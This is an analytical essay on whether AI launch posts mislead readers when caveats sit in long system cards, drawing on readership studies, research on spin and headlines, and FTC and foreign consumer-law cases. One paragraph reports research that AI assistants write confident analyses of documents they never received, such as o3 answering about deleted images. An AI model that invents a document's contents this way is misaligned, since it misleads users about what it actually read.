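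The calculation is less discouraging for AI models. A seller cares about lost revenue, not the number of people who leave, and one large business customer can be worth thousands of individual subscribers. But that customer will push for fixes to problems that affect its own use, such as prompt injection. It has much less reason to bargain over a finding about biological weapons, where most of the people at risk aren't customers.

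Shoppers could also have learned about the licenses secondhand. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular consumer and technology sites and found that in 148,552 browsing sessions, only three people had opened a page there with information about license terms. This result applies poorly to system cards, because commentators do work through those.

People's own accounts of whether they read policies are unreliable. In one survey, 65 percent of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, tested this by inviting 500 people in that age group to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone had to view the terms of service, but they spent only 81 seconds there on average, and 83 percent accepted terms that required them to give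 up a kidney or another "redundant organ" in exchange for the service.

Undergraduates had done no better in the original experiment, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*. Of 543 participants, 74 percent skipped the privacy policy, and 98 percent missed clauses in the terms of service about sharing data with the National Security Agency and surrendering a first-born child. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on those terms, but a few patient readers raised that figure, and the median was 14 seconds. Participants described the policies as a nuisance that stood between them and the service. They knew they were evaluating a website for a study, so they may have been more careless than with a real account, but records of actual software shoppers suggest that real behavior is no more careful.

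A more prominent link to the system card may not get many more people to read it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making software licenses more prominent had almost no effect on how many shoppers read them. Showing people the text itself works better. In an experiment by Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80 percent of 64 participants ignored a link to a policy, while those who saw its 451 words on the page spent close to a minute looking at them, long enough to read about half. For an AI company, this implies that a worrying finding will reach many more people as two sentences in the launch post than through a bigger button marked "Read the system card".

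All of these readers were ordinary consumers, and people who follow AI closely are more curious. SSRN, a site where scholars post papers, gives a rough idea of how such an audience behaves. Its page for the original NameDrop study shows 144,881 abstract views and 13,971 downloads, or about one download for every ten views. For the license study, the ratio is about one in seven. Some scholars will have read the journal version instead, and some downloads surely went unread. Still, the share of launch-post readers who open the system card probably lies between the software shoppers' one in 1,000 and the scholars' one in seven. That range is very wide, but even at the top of it, most readers never open the card.

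Annual reports resemble system cards more closely than licenses do. They are long, technical and partly negative, they matter to people with money at stake, and they often follow a cheerful press release. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) studied server logs from 2003 to 2012 for EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings. Investors requested the average public company's annual report only 28.4 times on the day of filing and the day after. The median company had nine requests on the first day, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018). The column also cited General Electric's finance chief, who said people downloaded the company's 2013 report from its own site just 800 times in a year.

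These figures understate readership because the logs miss investors who get the same information from Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance or a company's own website, as Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*. Raw log counts can also overstate readership because they include downloads by robots. The researchers' data page at Notre Dame describes how they cut more than 15 billion log entries to about 220 million records, partly by removing those downloads. Robots could also inflate an AI company's count of system card downloads.

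*The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* found that most users of EDGAR, the database of US company filings, visit only a few times a quarter, while a small group uses it almost daily. It also found that traffic rises when a company's stock performs poorly or the company corrects past accounts. If people read system cards in the same way, many will read them after something has gone wrong, too late to affect their decision to use the model.

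Many people never open the launch post. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75 percent of shares came from people who had not clicked the link first. All the links had been widely shared, and the rate was higher for partisan political content than for neutral content, so it may be lower for product news. The data cover only Facebook, although the researchers expect other platforms to be similar, according to a Penn State release on the study. When GPT-6 Astra was announced, people who didn't click saw only a headline, a sentence of preview text and perhaps Brockman's remark about the AGI era. They would have missed a careful paragraph halfway down the launch post, just as they would have missed a page in the card.

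### Do companies take advantage of this?

Low readership of technical documents doesn't prove that companies deliberately put bad news in them. A short announcement by a communications team will usually be more cheerful than a long report by specialists, even if nobody planned the difference. It would be stronger evidence of strategy if the difference in tone grew when a company had more to gain from it.

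*Managers' Use of Language Across Alternative Disclosure Outlets* (Davis and Tama-Sweet, 2012) compares the optimistic and pessimistic language in American public companies' earnings press releases with that in the longer SEC reports where managers discuss the results. Investors react at once to the press releases, but much less to the managers' discussion in the reports. Managers used less pessimistic language in the press releases, and companies with stronger incentives to influence investors shifted more of the pessimism to the reports. Extra pessimism in the reports was also associated with weaker performance later, so attentive readers could have learned from it.

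The finding is good evidence that managers in general consider the audience when choosing where to put bad news, although counting words is a crude way to measure candor. The law requires managers to discuss certain problems in the longer document, but that duty applies to every company, so it can't easily explain why the gap varies with incentives.

The study is weaker evidence about AI companies because Anthropic published the Fable 5 system card on the same day as the launch post and linked to it, whereas investors often have to wait for the longer filing. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with launch posts and system cards, so the evidence about AI companies consists of individual cases. A new study could compare the two documents over many releases and test whether the gap between them grows when a company is raising money or trailing a competitor.

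The best-known case of a company telling specialists one thing and the public another is ExxonMobil's record on climate change. In 2015, journalists reported that the company had long understood the danger while casting doubt on it in public. ExxonMobil replied by pointing to its scientists' published work and inviting critics to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)*, classifying 187 documents by the position each took. The documents included internal papers, scientific publications and 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from *The New York Times*.

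"Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)" found that 83 percent of the company's peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of its advertorials did, and 81 percent of them expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil objected that it couldn't have hidden science that its own researchers had published in journals. Supran and Oreskes agreed that the company had contributed to climate science. They replied that the papers reached a small number of specialists while the advertorials reached millions of newspaper readers, so the public could be misled even though the company had suppressed nothing. The company later objected that the study had mixed up two firms, since Mobil ran many of the advertorials and Exxon did much of the science before they merged in 1999. Supran and Oreskes responded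 in 2020 with a larger set of advertorials, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

ExxonMobil's first objection is essentially the "it was all in the card" defense, and the same reply applies to AI companies. Otherwise, the AI companies have a better case. ExxonMobil ran the advertorials for years, and they cast doubt on the proposition that the scientific papers supported. Most of the gaps in the Fable 5 launch post were omissions or softer wording, and anyone who doubted the post could open the card for free with one click.

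Some evidence also counts against the idea that AI companies push bad news as far back as possible. In the executive summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model, tested as an agent without its usual safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also acknowledged that the model had got worse at handling conversations about surveillance and influence operations. In the summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic was similarly direct about raising its estimate of catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to hide these results from people who open the card would not have put them on its first pages. But these summaries don't help people who never open the card, and the launch post has to serve those people.

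Commercial incentives affect what managers put in other announcements, so it is reasonable to suspect that they also affect what goes into a launch post. This evidence doesn't establish that anyone at a particular AI company moved a particular finding to where fewer people would see it.

### Asking a model to read the card

All the readership figures above come from before capable chatbots were widely available. A person can now give a 300-page system card to an AI model, ask for the most worrying findings that the launch post leaves out, and get an answer within minutes. If reading takes so little effort, perhaps a company can fairly expect people to do more of it.

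In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), Arbel and Becher used "smart readers" to mean language models that read contracts, privacy policies and other disclosures for consumers. These tools can simplify legal language, tailor the explanation to the person asking, interpret a clause in a given situation, and rank companies' terms. Much consumer law assumes that ordinary people can't do these things, so Arbel and Becher thought the tools could weaken the case for some of its protections. They also warned that smart readers make mistakes and that companies could write text designed to fool them.

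All four abilities would help with system cards. A hospital could ask which findings matter for medical use, and a parent could ask about conversations with teenagers. Ranking would be especially useful because, as Campsie and colleagues observe, companies run different tests and often report the same test under different conditions. However, a model can't compare results that a company never published.

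The research on licenses gives some reason for optimism. Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding a license, since finding one online took almost no effort. AI models reduce the effort of reading and understanding, but a person still has to think of asking. Someone who has just read that a model is "safe for general use" has less reason to check than someone who has read nothing, so a reassuring headline discourages people from asking an AI the questions that would correct it. No one seems to have measured how many people ask a chatbot about a system card.

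AI assistants' answers about these documents may also be wrong. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes how a file upload can fail without warning while the assistant writes a plausible analysis anyway. It cites OpenAI tests in which the company's o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7 percent of the time. That model dates from 2025 and the test used images, so the figure is little guide to how often a current model would invent the contents of a system card. Readers can catch this kind of failure by asking for exact quotations with page numbers and looking up one or two. That check doesn't catch an accurate summary that leaves out the finding that matters, and nobody appears to have tested how often models leave out such findings when they summarize system cards.

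Companies may also start writing for the software that reads their documents. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies expecting more machine readers made their financial filings easier for software to parse and avoided words that algorithms treat as negative. They did not similarly avoid words that count as negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. Modern language models are harder to fool than the word lists algorithms used then, but companies have the same incentive to try. AI companies also make the tools that people would use to check them. Someone who asks ChatGPT to summarize an OpenAI system card relies on OpenAI for both the document and the summary, though they can also ask a competitor's model.

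AI tools therefore make it fairer to expect reading from people who already have a reason to investigate, such as a business choosing a supplier or a developer whose product depends on the model. They change much less for a member of the public who has seen only the headline. They also help the company, which can ask a model to compare the draft launch post with the card before publishing and list every worrying finding that the post omits or softens. That one check would save every reader from having to do it.

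## Does accurate detail further down correct a misleading headline?

Some people read both the launch post and the system card, or at least the card's executive summary. A misleading post would do these readers little harm if the card reliably corrected it. Experiments on medical papers and news articles suggest that accurate detail can correct a misleading summary when the detail is close by and plainly conflicts with the summary. It works less well when the conflict is subtle, or when readers must judge for themselves what the evidence shows.

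### Doctors and spun abstracts

A medical paper, like an AI release, has a short summary and a fuller account. The abstract summarizes the paper in one paragraph, and the body gives the full results. Doctors short of time often read only the abstract. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, studied trials in which the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the primary outcome, the main thing the trial set out to measure. They defined "spin" as reporting that plays up a benefit in such a trial or distracts readers from the nonsignificant result, whatever the motive. They found it in 58 percent of the reports.

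The body of a paper can be as misleading as its abstract. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 papers and reports spin in 57 percent of the abstracts and 67 percent of the main texts. Press releases are more like launch posts than papers are. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found spin in 47 percent of 70 releases, but also in 40 percent of the matching abstracts' conclusions, so press offices aren't the only source of it.

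Spin changes what experts conclude, at least slightly. In the SPIIN trial, which Boutron and colleagues published in 2014, 300 clinicians with research experience each read one abstract of a cancer trial. Half read an original abstract with spin, and half read a version the researchers had rewritten without it. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that clinicians who read the originals rated the treatment's likely benefit at 3.6 out of 10, while those who read the rewritten versions rated it at 2.9. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35 points. Clinicians who read the originals also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they seem to have sensed a problem and still felt more hopeful about the treatment.

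The SPIIN participants didn't see the full papers, and spun abstracts often left out or blurred the main result, so the trial shows what a misleading summary does on its own. Shinohara and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, came closer to testing whether accurate detail corrects a misleading summary. They gave each of 567 Japanese primary care doctors one of five abstracts, and every version stated the main results correctly. Of these doctors, 286 received a conclusion that overstated the benefit, and the other 281 received one that matched the results.

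The overstatement did not measurably change how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was. The average rating was 4.10 out of 10 with the overstatement and 4.18 without it, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect. The doctors also considered the overstated conclusions less valid (3.88 against 4.84), and more than 60 percent said they had relied mainly on the results section.

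This is the best experimental evidence for the companies' side, but it has limits. Only 11 percent of the invited doctors visited the study's website, and they were probably keener readers of research than their colleagues. The correct numbers were a few lines above the conclusion, in a text that took most of these doctors under four minutes to read and rate. Some of the overstatements were also mild, since the "overstated" conclusion in two of the five abstracts still reported that the treatment had failed on the main outcome.

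The doctors' ratings also varied around the average. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalyzed the data and found that 127 of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion (44 percent) rated its validity at five or higher. Doctors who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of rating it below five, and the odds fell by a third for every ten years in practice. The researchers also gave sound conclusions low ratings more often, so part of their advantage was general suspicion. Bloggers who work through system cards probably resemble these researchers more than a typical customer does.

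### Headlines above accurate articles

In the first experiment of *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014), 51 undergraduates read invented news articles, some factual and some opinion. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 percent in the past year after falling by 10 percent over a decade, and explained that the long decline was what mattered. Each student saw it under one of two true headlines, "Downward trend in burglary rate" or "Number of burglaries going up".

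Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that students who had seen the misleading headlines scored 46 percent on a surprise quiz about the factual articles, while the others scored 58 percent. But the misleading headlines didn't distort their conclusions, since students predicted that burglaries would fall the next year whichever headline they had read, according to Maria Konnikova's *New Yorker* article, reposted by 5election as *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015).

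The opinion articles produced the opposite pattern. One article contrasted a citizen's worries about genetically modified food with a scientist's view that it was safe. The headline had no effect on what students remembered, but those who read in the headline that such foods "may pose long-term health risks" predicted far higher public health costs than the evidence in the article supported. In a second experiment, 47 students saw crime reports with a photograph of one of the people involved. They rated a victim's face more negatively when the headline was about the criminal, even though the text and caption made clear who was pictured.

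The samples were small and the students answered soon after reading, so it is unclear how large the effects are or how long they last. But the contrast between factual and opinion articles is useful for thinking about system cards. A developer might read that Fable 5 is Anthropic's "most robust" general model, then see from the card's figures that Opus 4.8 did much better against browser attacks. That developer can tell which to trust. Anthropic's heavily qualified judgment that the danger from biological weapons is "low" is more like the article on modified food, because readers must decide how much weight to give the qualifications. Someone who has just read that the model is "safe for general use" may well give the most weight to "low".

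### Why a first impression can last

Ecker and colleagues proposed two explanations. A headline pushes readers toward one interpretation of what follows, so they notice and remember what fits it. Readers also struggle to update their memory after forming a misconception, even after reading the correct information. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) describes the second problem in studies of news stories that reporters later corrected. People kept using the discredited information when they drew conclusions, possibly because they remembered the original claim but failed to connect the correction with it.

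Research on false news headlines suggests that a correction works better when it repeats the claim it corrects. Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim found in two experiments that reminding people of the false headline improved their memory and the accuracy of their beliefs. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), people recognized corrections most confidently when the corrections gave both the false and true versions. According to *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, corrections shown during or right after a false headline reduced belief in it a week later, but corrections shown beforehand did not.

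These results show that plain corrections work, at least against outright falsehoods. But companies organize the findings in system cards by subject, not as corrections to the launch post, so readers have to work out which sentence in the post each finding qualifies.

A disclaimer that only tells people to be careful may do very little. In an experiment in Daylian Cain's doctoral dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the person who supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, and others read that the person wanted them to answer too low. A third group read a vague warning modeled on financial firms' standard disclaimers, and a fourth learned that the suggestions were random. The students could win money for accuracy, yet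 the suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. With only 112 students in four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Cain also cites a mock-jury study in which the judge told jurors that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award still rose from $15 million to $50 million when the plaintiff suggested $50 million to $150 million instead of $15 million to $50 million. Anthropic's "over 1,000 hours of testing" could likewise keep influencing readers after they learn that the figure was an estimate for a different model. A general reference to the card for more detail is most like the vague warning in Cain's experiment, because it doesn't tell readers which way the post might mislead them.

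A headline can also affect what people look up next. In *The Power of Framing* (2025), Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger had participants run searches and choose among headlines, and found that the framing of the headlines changed their next queries. The effect was modest and faded with time. Still, someone who reads a launch post about safeguards before the system card might ask a chatbot how the safeguards work and never ask which tests went badly.

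### What a direct test would look like

SPIIN suggests that a reassuring launch post, read alone, would shift beliefs a little, even among experts. The Japanese trial suggests that accurate figures right beside the claim would remove this effect for attentive professionals. Ecker's opinion articles suggest that some of the effect would remain among general readers when the finding is a matter of judgment. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these predictions with a launch post and a system card.

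Researchers could easily run such a test by showing one group the Fable 5 launch post, a second group the card's two-page executive summary, and a third group the post followed by the summary, then asking everyone how often they expect the model to take reckless actions. If people who read both expected fewer reckless actions than people who read only the summary, the post would still be influencing them after the correction. About 350 people in each group would give a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as SPIIN's. The researchers should also ask about browsing, which Anthropic left out of the summary, because reading both texts can't correct an impression that neither addresses.

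### Does disclosure make the speaker bolder?

Publishing a finding may also affect how the company words its announcement. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied how advisers behave after a disclosure, using 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for guessing accurately. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. In the second group, some estimators saw a note disclosing the adviser's incentive in large bold type under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

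| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Estimators departed from the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice itself rose by $4. The average guess was closest to the truth with disclosure because students tended to undervalue the jars, but individual guesses were further off. Estimators also earned less, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

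Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the skepticism they expect, or they may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person has been warned. The first explanation fits AI companies poorly, since a company has little reason to expect readers to discount a launch post because of a card they haven't opened. Moral licensing is more plausible. An employee uneasy about calling a model "safe" may approve the word more readily because the caveats are public.

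Other researchers have had mixed results. Cain and colleagues ran a follow-up with house prices, and the news release *A study of house prices* (2010) quotes their conclusion that people find manipulative advice more permissible after a disclosure. Sunita Sah's direct replication of that follow-up (2019) again found more biased advice with disclosure. It found little or no effect on recipients' estimates, though across both studies recipients ended up with less money when there was disclosure. By contrast, Ismayilov and Potters, in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found deceptive advice equally common with and without disclosure, and their advisers didn't consider deception more acceptable after disclosing.

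The setting may explain some of the disagreement. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased, apparently by reminding them to put clients first. In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could damage their reputations or when clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, objected that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to prove, whereas real advisers can usually claim they meant well. Cain has a stake in the original finding, but the objection is reasonable. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also concluded from an experiment with coin jars that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

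For AI companies, moral licensing is therefore a plausible risk that nobody has demonstrated. A system card gives readers the findings, whereas the coin-jar advisers disclosed only a motive, so a careful reader of the card is much better off than the estimators were. Critics can also use the card to catch a company out, as they did within hours over Fable 5's hidden safeguard. This scrutiny works best on claims anyone can check, such as the number of new safeguards. It works less well on words like "safe" and "low", which are hard to prove false, so any licensing effect is more likely to appear in them.

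A long model card might even make the launch announcement more persuasive. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest that people may trust advisers who disclose conflicts of interest too much, partly because they take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. Similarly, customers who know that a company has published 300 pages about a model's faults, but haven't read them, may be more willing to believe its two-page announcement.

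## When does fine print save an advertisement under consumer law?

Long before AI companies published system cards, advertisers argued that fine print made up for misleading claims, and regulators and courts have mostly rejected that argument. Under American consumer law, a true statement elsewhere keeps an advertisement from being deceptive only if it changes what reasonable people understand the advertisement to mean. A disclosure can do that if it is close to the claim, easy to understand and consistent with it. Disclosures that contradict the headline or can be found only through a vague link usually fail.

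No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI company's claim that its model is safe, so the conclusions about launch posts rest on analogies with cases about cheese, loans and tax software.

### The FTC's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (1983) explained what it means by "deceptive" in a policy statement that drew on decades of its own decisions, and courts have relied on it since. The test has three parts:

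1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.
2. The people likely to be misled are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC judges this by the advertisement's net impression.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety.

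If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it is the less common reading. Misleading a significant minority is enough. But sellers aren't liable for every unreasonable reading. For example, bakers don't have to correct the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The intended audience also matters. The FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. A launch post is harder to judge because it addresses both developers, many of whom know what a system card is, and the public, most of whom probably don't.

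Leaving out information that customers would have liked to know is deceptive only when it turns what the company did say into a half-truth. An AI company therefore doesn't have to list every bad test result in its launch post, but if it calls misbehavior "low", it has to include whatever readers need to avoid misunderstanding the word.

The FTC wrote that accurate text may not remedy a misleading headline "because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline". The decisions it cited had different outcomes. Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey of service technicians. Fine print couldn't correct the headline's description of who had taken part, since Litton had surveyed only agencies it had authorized. But fine print was enough for a less important detail about which brands the technicians serviced. In another case, the text of a contest advertisement corrected a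 possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. By that reasoning, a system card would correct a launch post if customers had to read the relevant passage before using the model.

The closest of these older parallels comes from cigarettes. In 1964, when the FTC considered whether warnings on packets could make up for what the advertisements left out, it wrote that "dishonest advertising is not cured or excused by honest labeling". The advertising also needed a warning if a substantial number of consumers would be misled to their detriment without one.

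### True statements that failed

In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (O'Scannlain, 2006), a federal appeals court held that a mailing was deceptive as a matter of law, even though it disclosed the terms in small print, because its front gave the impression of a refund. The defendants' companies had sent about 4.4 million offers, most of them with a $3.50 check attached to something that looked like an invoice. The small print, on the back, explained that anyone who cashed the check was agreeing to pay $19.95 or $29.95 a month for internet access. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed theirs, and fewer than 1 percent of them ever logged on.

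One of the companies had commissioned a study in which 87.9 percent of 256 people who read the back understood the deal. The study didn't help the company, because it showed only that people can understand fine print once someone has drawn their attention to it. An AI company would have the same problem if it defended a launch post by showing that people who read page 97 of the system card understand it.

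Kraft v. FTC, which another appeals court decided in 1992, shows that an advertiser can mislead with an accurate number. Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, and linked this to children's need for calcium. The milk claim was true, but about 30 percent of the calcium was lost in processing. Kraft later added a line in small type stating that a slice had 70 percent of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements still implied a slice had all of it. It also held that the agency doesn't need a consumer survey when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement.

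The online lender LendingClub promised "no hidden fees", but according to the FTC's *LendingClub Corporation First Amended Complaint*, it deducted an up-front fee that left borrowers hundreds or even thousands of dollars short of what they expected. The offer page disclosed the fee to anyone who clicked a small green question mark beside the term "APR". The pop-up text, reproduced in the law firm Manatt's note *FTC Doesn't Hide Action Over LendingClub's Allegedly Hidden Fees*, began with a definition of "annual percentage rate" and mentioned the fee, $350 in that example, only at the end.

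The FTC (2018) quoted LendingClub's own compliance review, which warned that the omission "could be perceived as deceptive", and a lawyer for a large investor, who found that the fee appeared once, in "relative obscurity". The FTC later announced that LendingClub had agreed to pay $18 million and to disclose the fee clearly and conspicuously. Because the company settled, the case is better evidence of what the FTC will challenge than of what a court would hold. Similarly, if a safety team warned in writing that a launch post would mislead readers, that warning could end up in a complaint.

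### "Free" tax returns, and a case the FTC lost

The FTC's fullest recent discussion of these questions is *In the Matter of Intuit Inc*, decided in January 2024. Intuit had advertised its TurboTax software in commercials where the actors said almost nothing but "free", though about two-thirds of taxpayers didn't qualify for the free version. Most of the advertisements mentioned in small print or in passing that the offer was for "simple tax returns", and many sent viewers to the website for details. Commissioner Bedoya, writing for a unanimous Commission, found the advertisements deceptive.

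In Intuit's own test, 48 percent of people who saw a commercial with the small print agreed that TurboTax would let them file for free, compared with 45, 45 and 57 percent for three commercials without it. The commercials differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the small print made people less likely to expect free filing. Nathan Novemsky, a Yale marketing professor who testified for the FTC's lawyers, surveyed people who didn't qualify to file for free. Among those who hadn't used TurboTax in the past three years, 55 percent wrongly believed that they had a simple return. Many of them would have had no reason to look up the definition, because they thought they already knew what "simple" meant. Readers of a launch post may make the same assumption about "safe" and "low".

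Intuit replied, reasonably, that nobody could use TurboTax without visiting the website, where the eligibility rules were available, and that the software told people they had to upgrade before they could finish. The company also cited court decisions that allowed the back label of a food package to clarify an ambiguous front label. Bedoya answered that shoppers in those cases had both labels in front of them at once. Under the first-contact rule, which courts have applied for more than half a century, a seller breaks the law if it attracts a customer by deception, even if the customer learns the truth before paying. By then the customer has spent time on the product and seen more advertising.

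In March 2026 Judge Jones (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the FTC's order against Intuit in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*. The court held that the Constitution requires a federal court, not the FTC's in-house judge, to decide claims of deceptive advertising. It called the order "remarkably broad" but didn't decide whether the commercials were misleading. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in June that the government would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling and that the FTC can still bring such claims in federal court.

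Bedoya's opinion therefore shows how the FTC reasons but isn't binding precedent. The net-impression and first-contact rules don't depend on it, since both come from older court decisions that the Fifth Circuit left alone. The FTC will probably now have to prove future cases to a federal judge, which it has failed to do before.

In FTC v. DIRECTV, the agency argued that the satellite television company had advertised low monthly prices without adequately disclosing that customers had to sign up for two years and would pay more in the second year. It sought almost $4 billion over some 40,000 advertisements. In August 2018, after hearing the FTC's evidence, Judge Haywood Gilliam ruled for DIRECTV on most of the case. He found that the advertisements varied, that many stated the terms in legible type, and that the FTC had not proved they all left customers with the same false impression. The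 FTC later dropped the rest of the case.

That result matters for AI because critics tend to assert what a launch post conveys without asking readers. Kraft lets a regulator rely on its own reading when an implied claim is clear, but a regulator would want a survey for a disputed word like "safe", and nobody appears to have conducted one.

### When can a qualification sit behind a link?

An interested reader can immediately open a system card linked from a launch post, unlike a web page whose address flashes by in a television commercial. The FTC accepts that this difference matters. Its staff first issued guidance on online disclosures in 2000, and the March 2013 revision, *.com Disclosures*, is the closest thing to a rule on launch posts.

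According to the 2013 guidance, a company shouldn't use a link for a qualification that is integral to the claim. That belongs on the same page, right beside the claim, especially if it concerns cost or certain matters of health and safety. Other details can sit behind a link that meets several conditions:

- The link is obvious and close to the claim it qualifies.
- Its label tells readers what kind of information it leads to and why that information matters.
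- It takes them directly to the disclosure.
- The company monitors how many people click, and changes the design if too few do.

Bedoya quoted the staff's warning that links labeled only "details" or "more information" are likely to be inadequate. A link labeled "system card" that opens a 300-page PDF at the cover has much the same weakness. It would be far better if it read "Fable 5 is easier to hijack than Opus 4.8 when browsing" and opened at page 97, although the label itself would then disclose the finding. The advice on monitoring clicks also matters, because AI companies could easily measure what share of a launch post's readers open the card. A company that knew the share was tiny would struggle to argue that it expected the card to correct the post.

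In their *Joint FCC/FTC Policy Statement for the Advertising of Dial-Around* (2000), which concerned long-distance telephone services, the FCC and FTC told advertisers that a website can offer more information but can't cure a misleading claim in the advertisement itself. They also distinguished claims that need qualifying from claims that are false, such as a headline promising "All day. All night. All calls. 10¢ a minute" for a rate that applied only to state-to-state calls in the evening and on weekends. Even a prominent disclosure would probably not cure that claim, because it would contradict the headline. FTC staff likewise wrote in a 2014 blog post that a footnote can't take back what a headline promises.

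In the same post, they described "clear and conspicuous" as a performance standard. A disclosure meets it if people notice, read and understand it, whatever the size of the type. The standard is demanding, but companies can decide how to meet it.

The 2013 guidance is staff advice, not law. In June 2022 the FTC asked for public comments on revising it and said some companies were wrongly citing it to justify hiding disclosures behind links. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a replacement since, and it relied on the 2013 version in the Intuit case.

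An AI company might argue that the launch post and the system card are parts of a single presentation, so a regulator should judge them together. The FTC does consider the whole course of dealing, and Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, describes a case in which the agency applied the net-impression test to every step a customer took toward a purchase. But the agency used that approach against sellers who disclosed their terms late in the process. It wouldn't help an AI company, because typical customers don't see the system card before they use the model.

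### Australia, Germany and Britain

Courts and regulators abroad have reached similar results. Their rules also address how carefully the buyer was likely to be reading and whether the headline was false or only incomplete, which the American cases leave a little vague.

The High Court of Australia considered how closely buyers read advertisements in ACCC v TPG Internet (2013), a case brought by the country's consumer regulator. TPG had advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month. Customers also had to rent a home telephone line from TPG for another A$30 a month and pay a setup fee, which the advertisements disclosed less prominently. An intermediate court had mostly sided with TPG, reasoning that ordinary buyers would read the whole advertisement and know that companies often sell broadband and telephone service together. The High Court disagreed by a majority and restored a penalty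 of A$2 million. It held that the dominant message was the A$29.99 price, that many people would take in only the general thrust of an advertisement they hadn't gone looking for, and that TPG was not excused because customers would learn the full price before signing up.

The court distinguished an earlier case, Parkdale v Puxu (1982), about furniture that closely resembled a competitor's. People buying an expensive sofa in a showroom could reasonably be expected to look at the label, so the manufacturer had not misled them. The distinction gives AI companies a defense against some complaints. A bank that spends months choosing a model is like the furniture buyer, while someone who sees "safe for general use" in a news feed is like TPG's audience. Even against the bank, the defense is limited, because the furniture label was short and attached to the sofa, unlike most technical documents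 about AI models.

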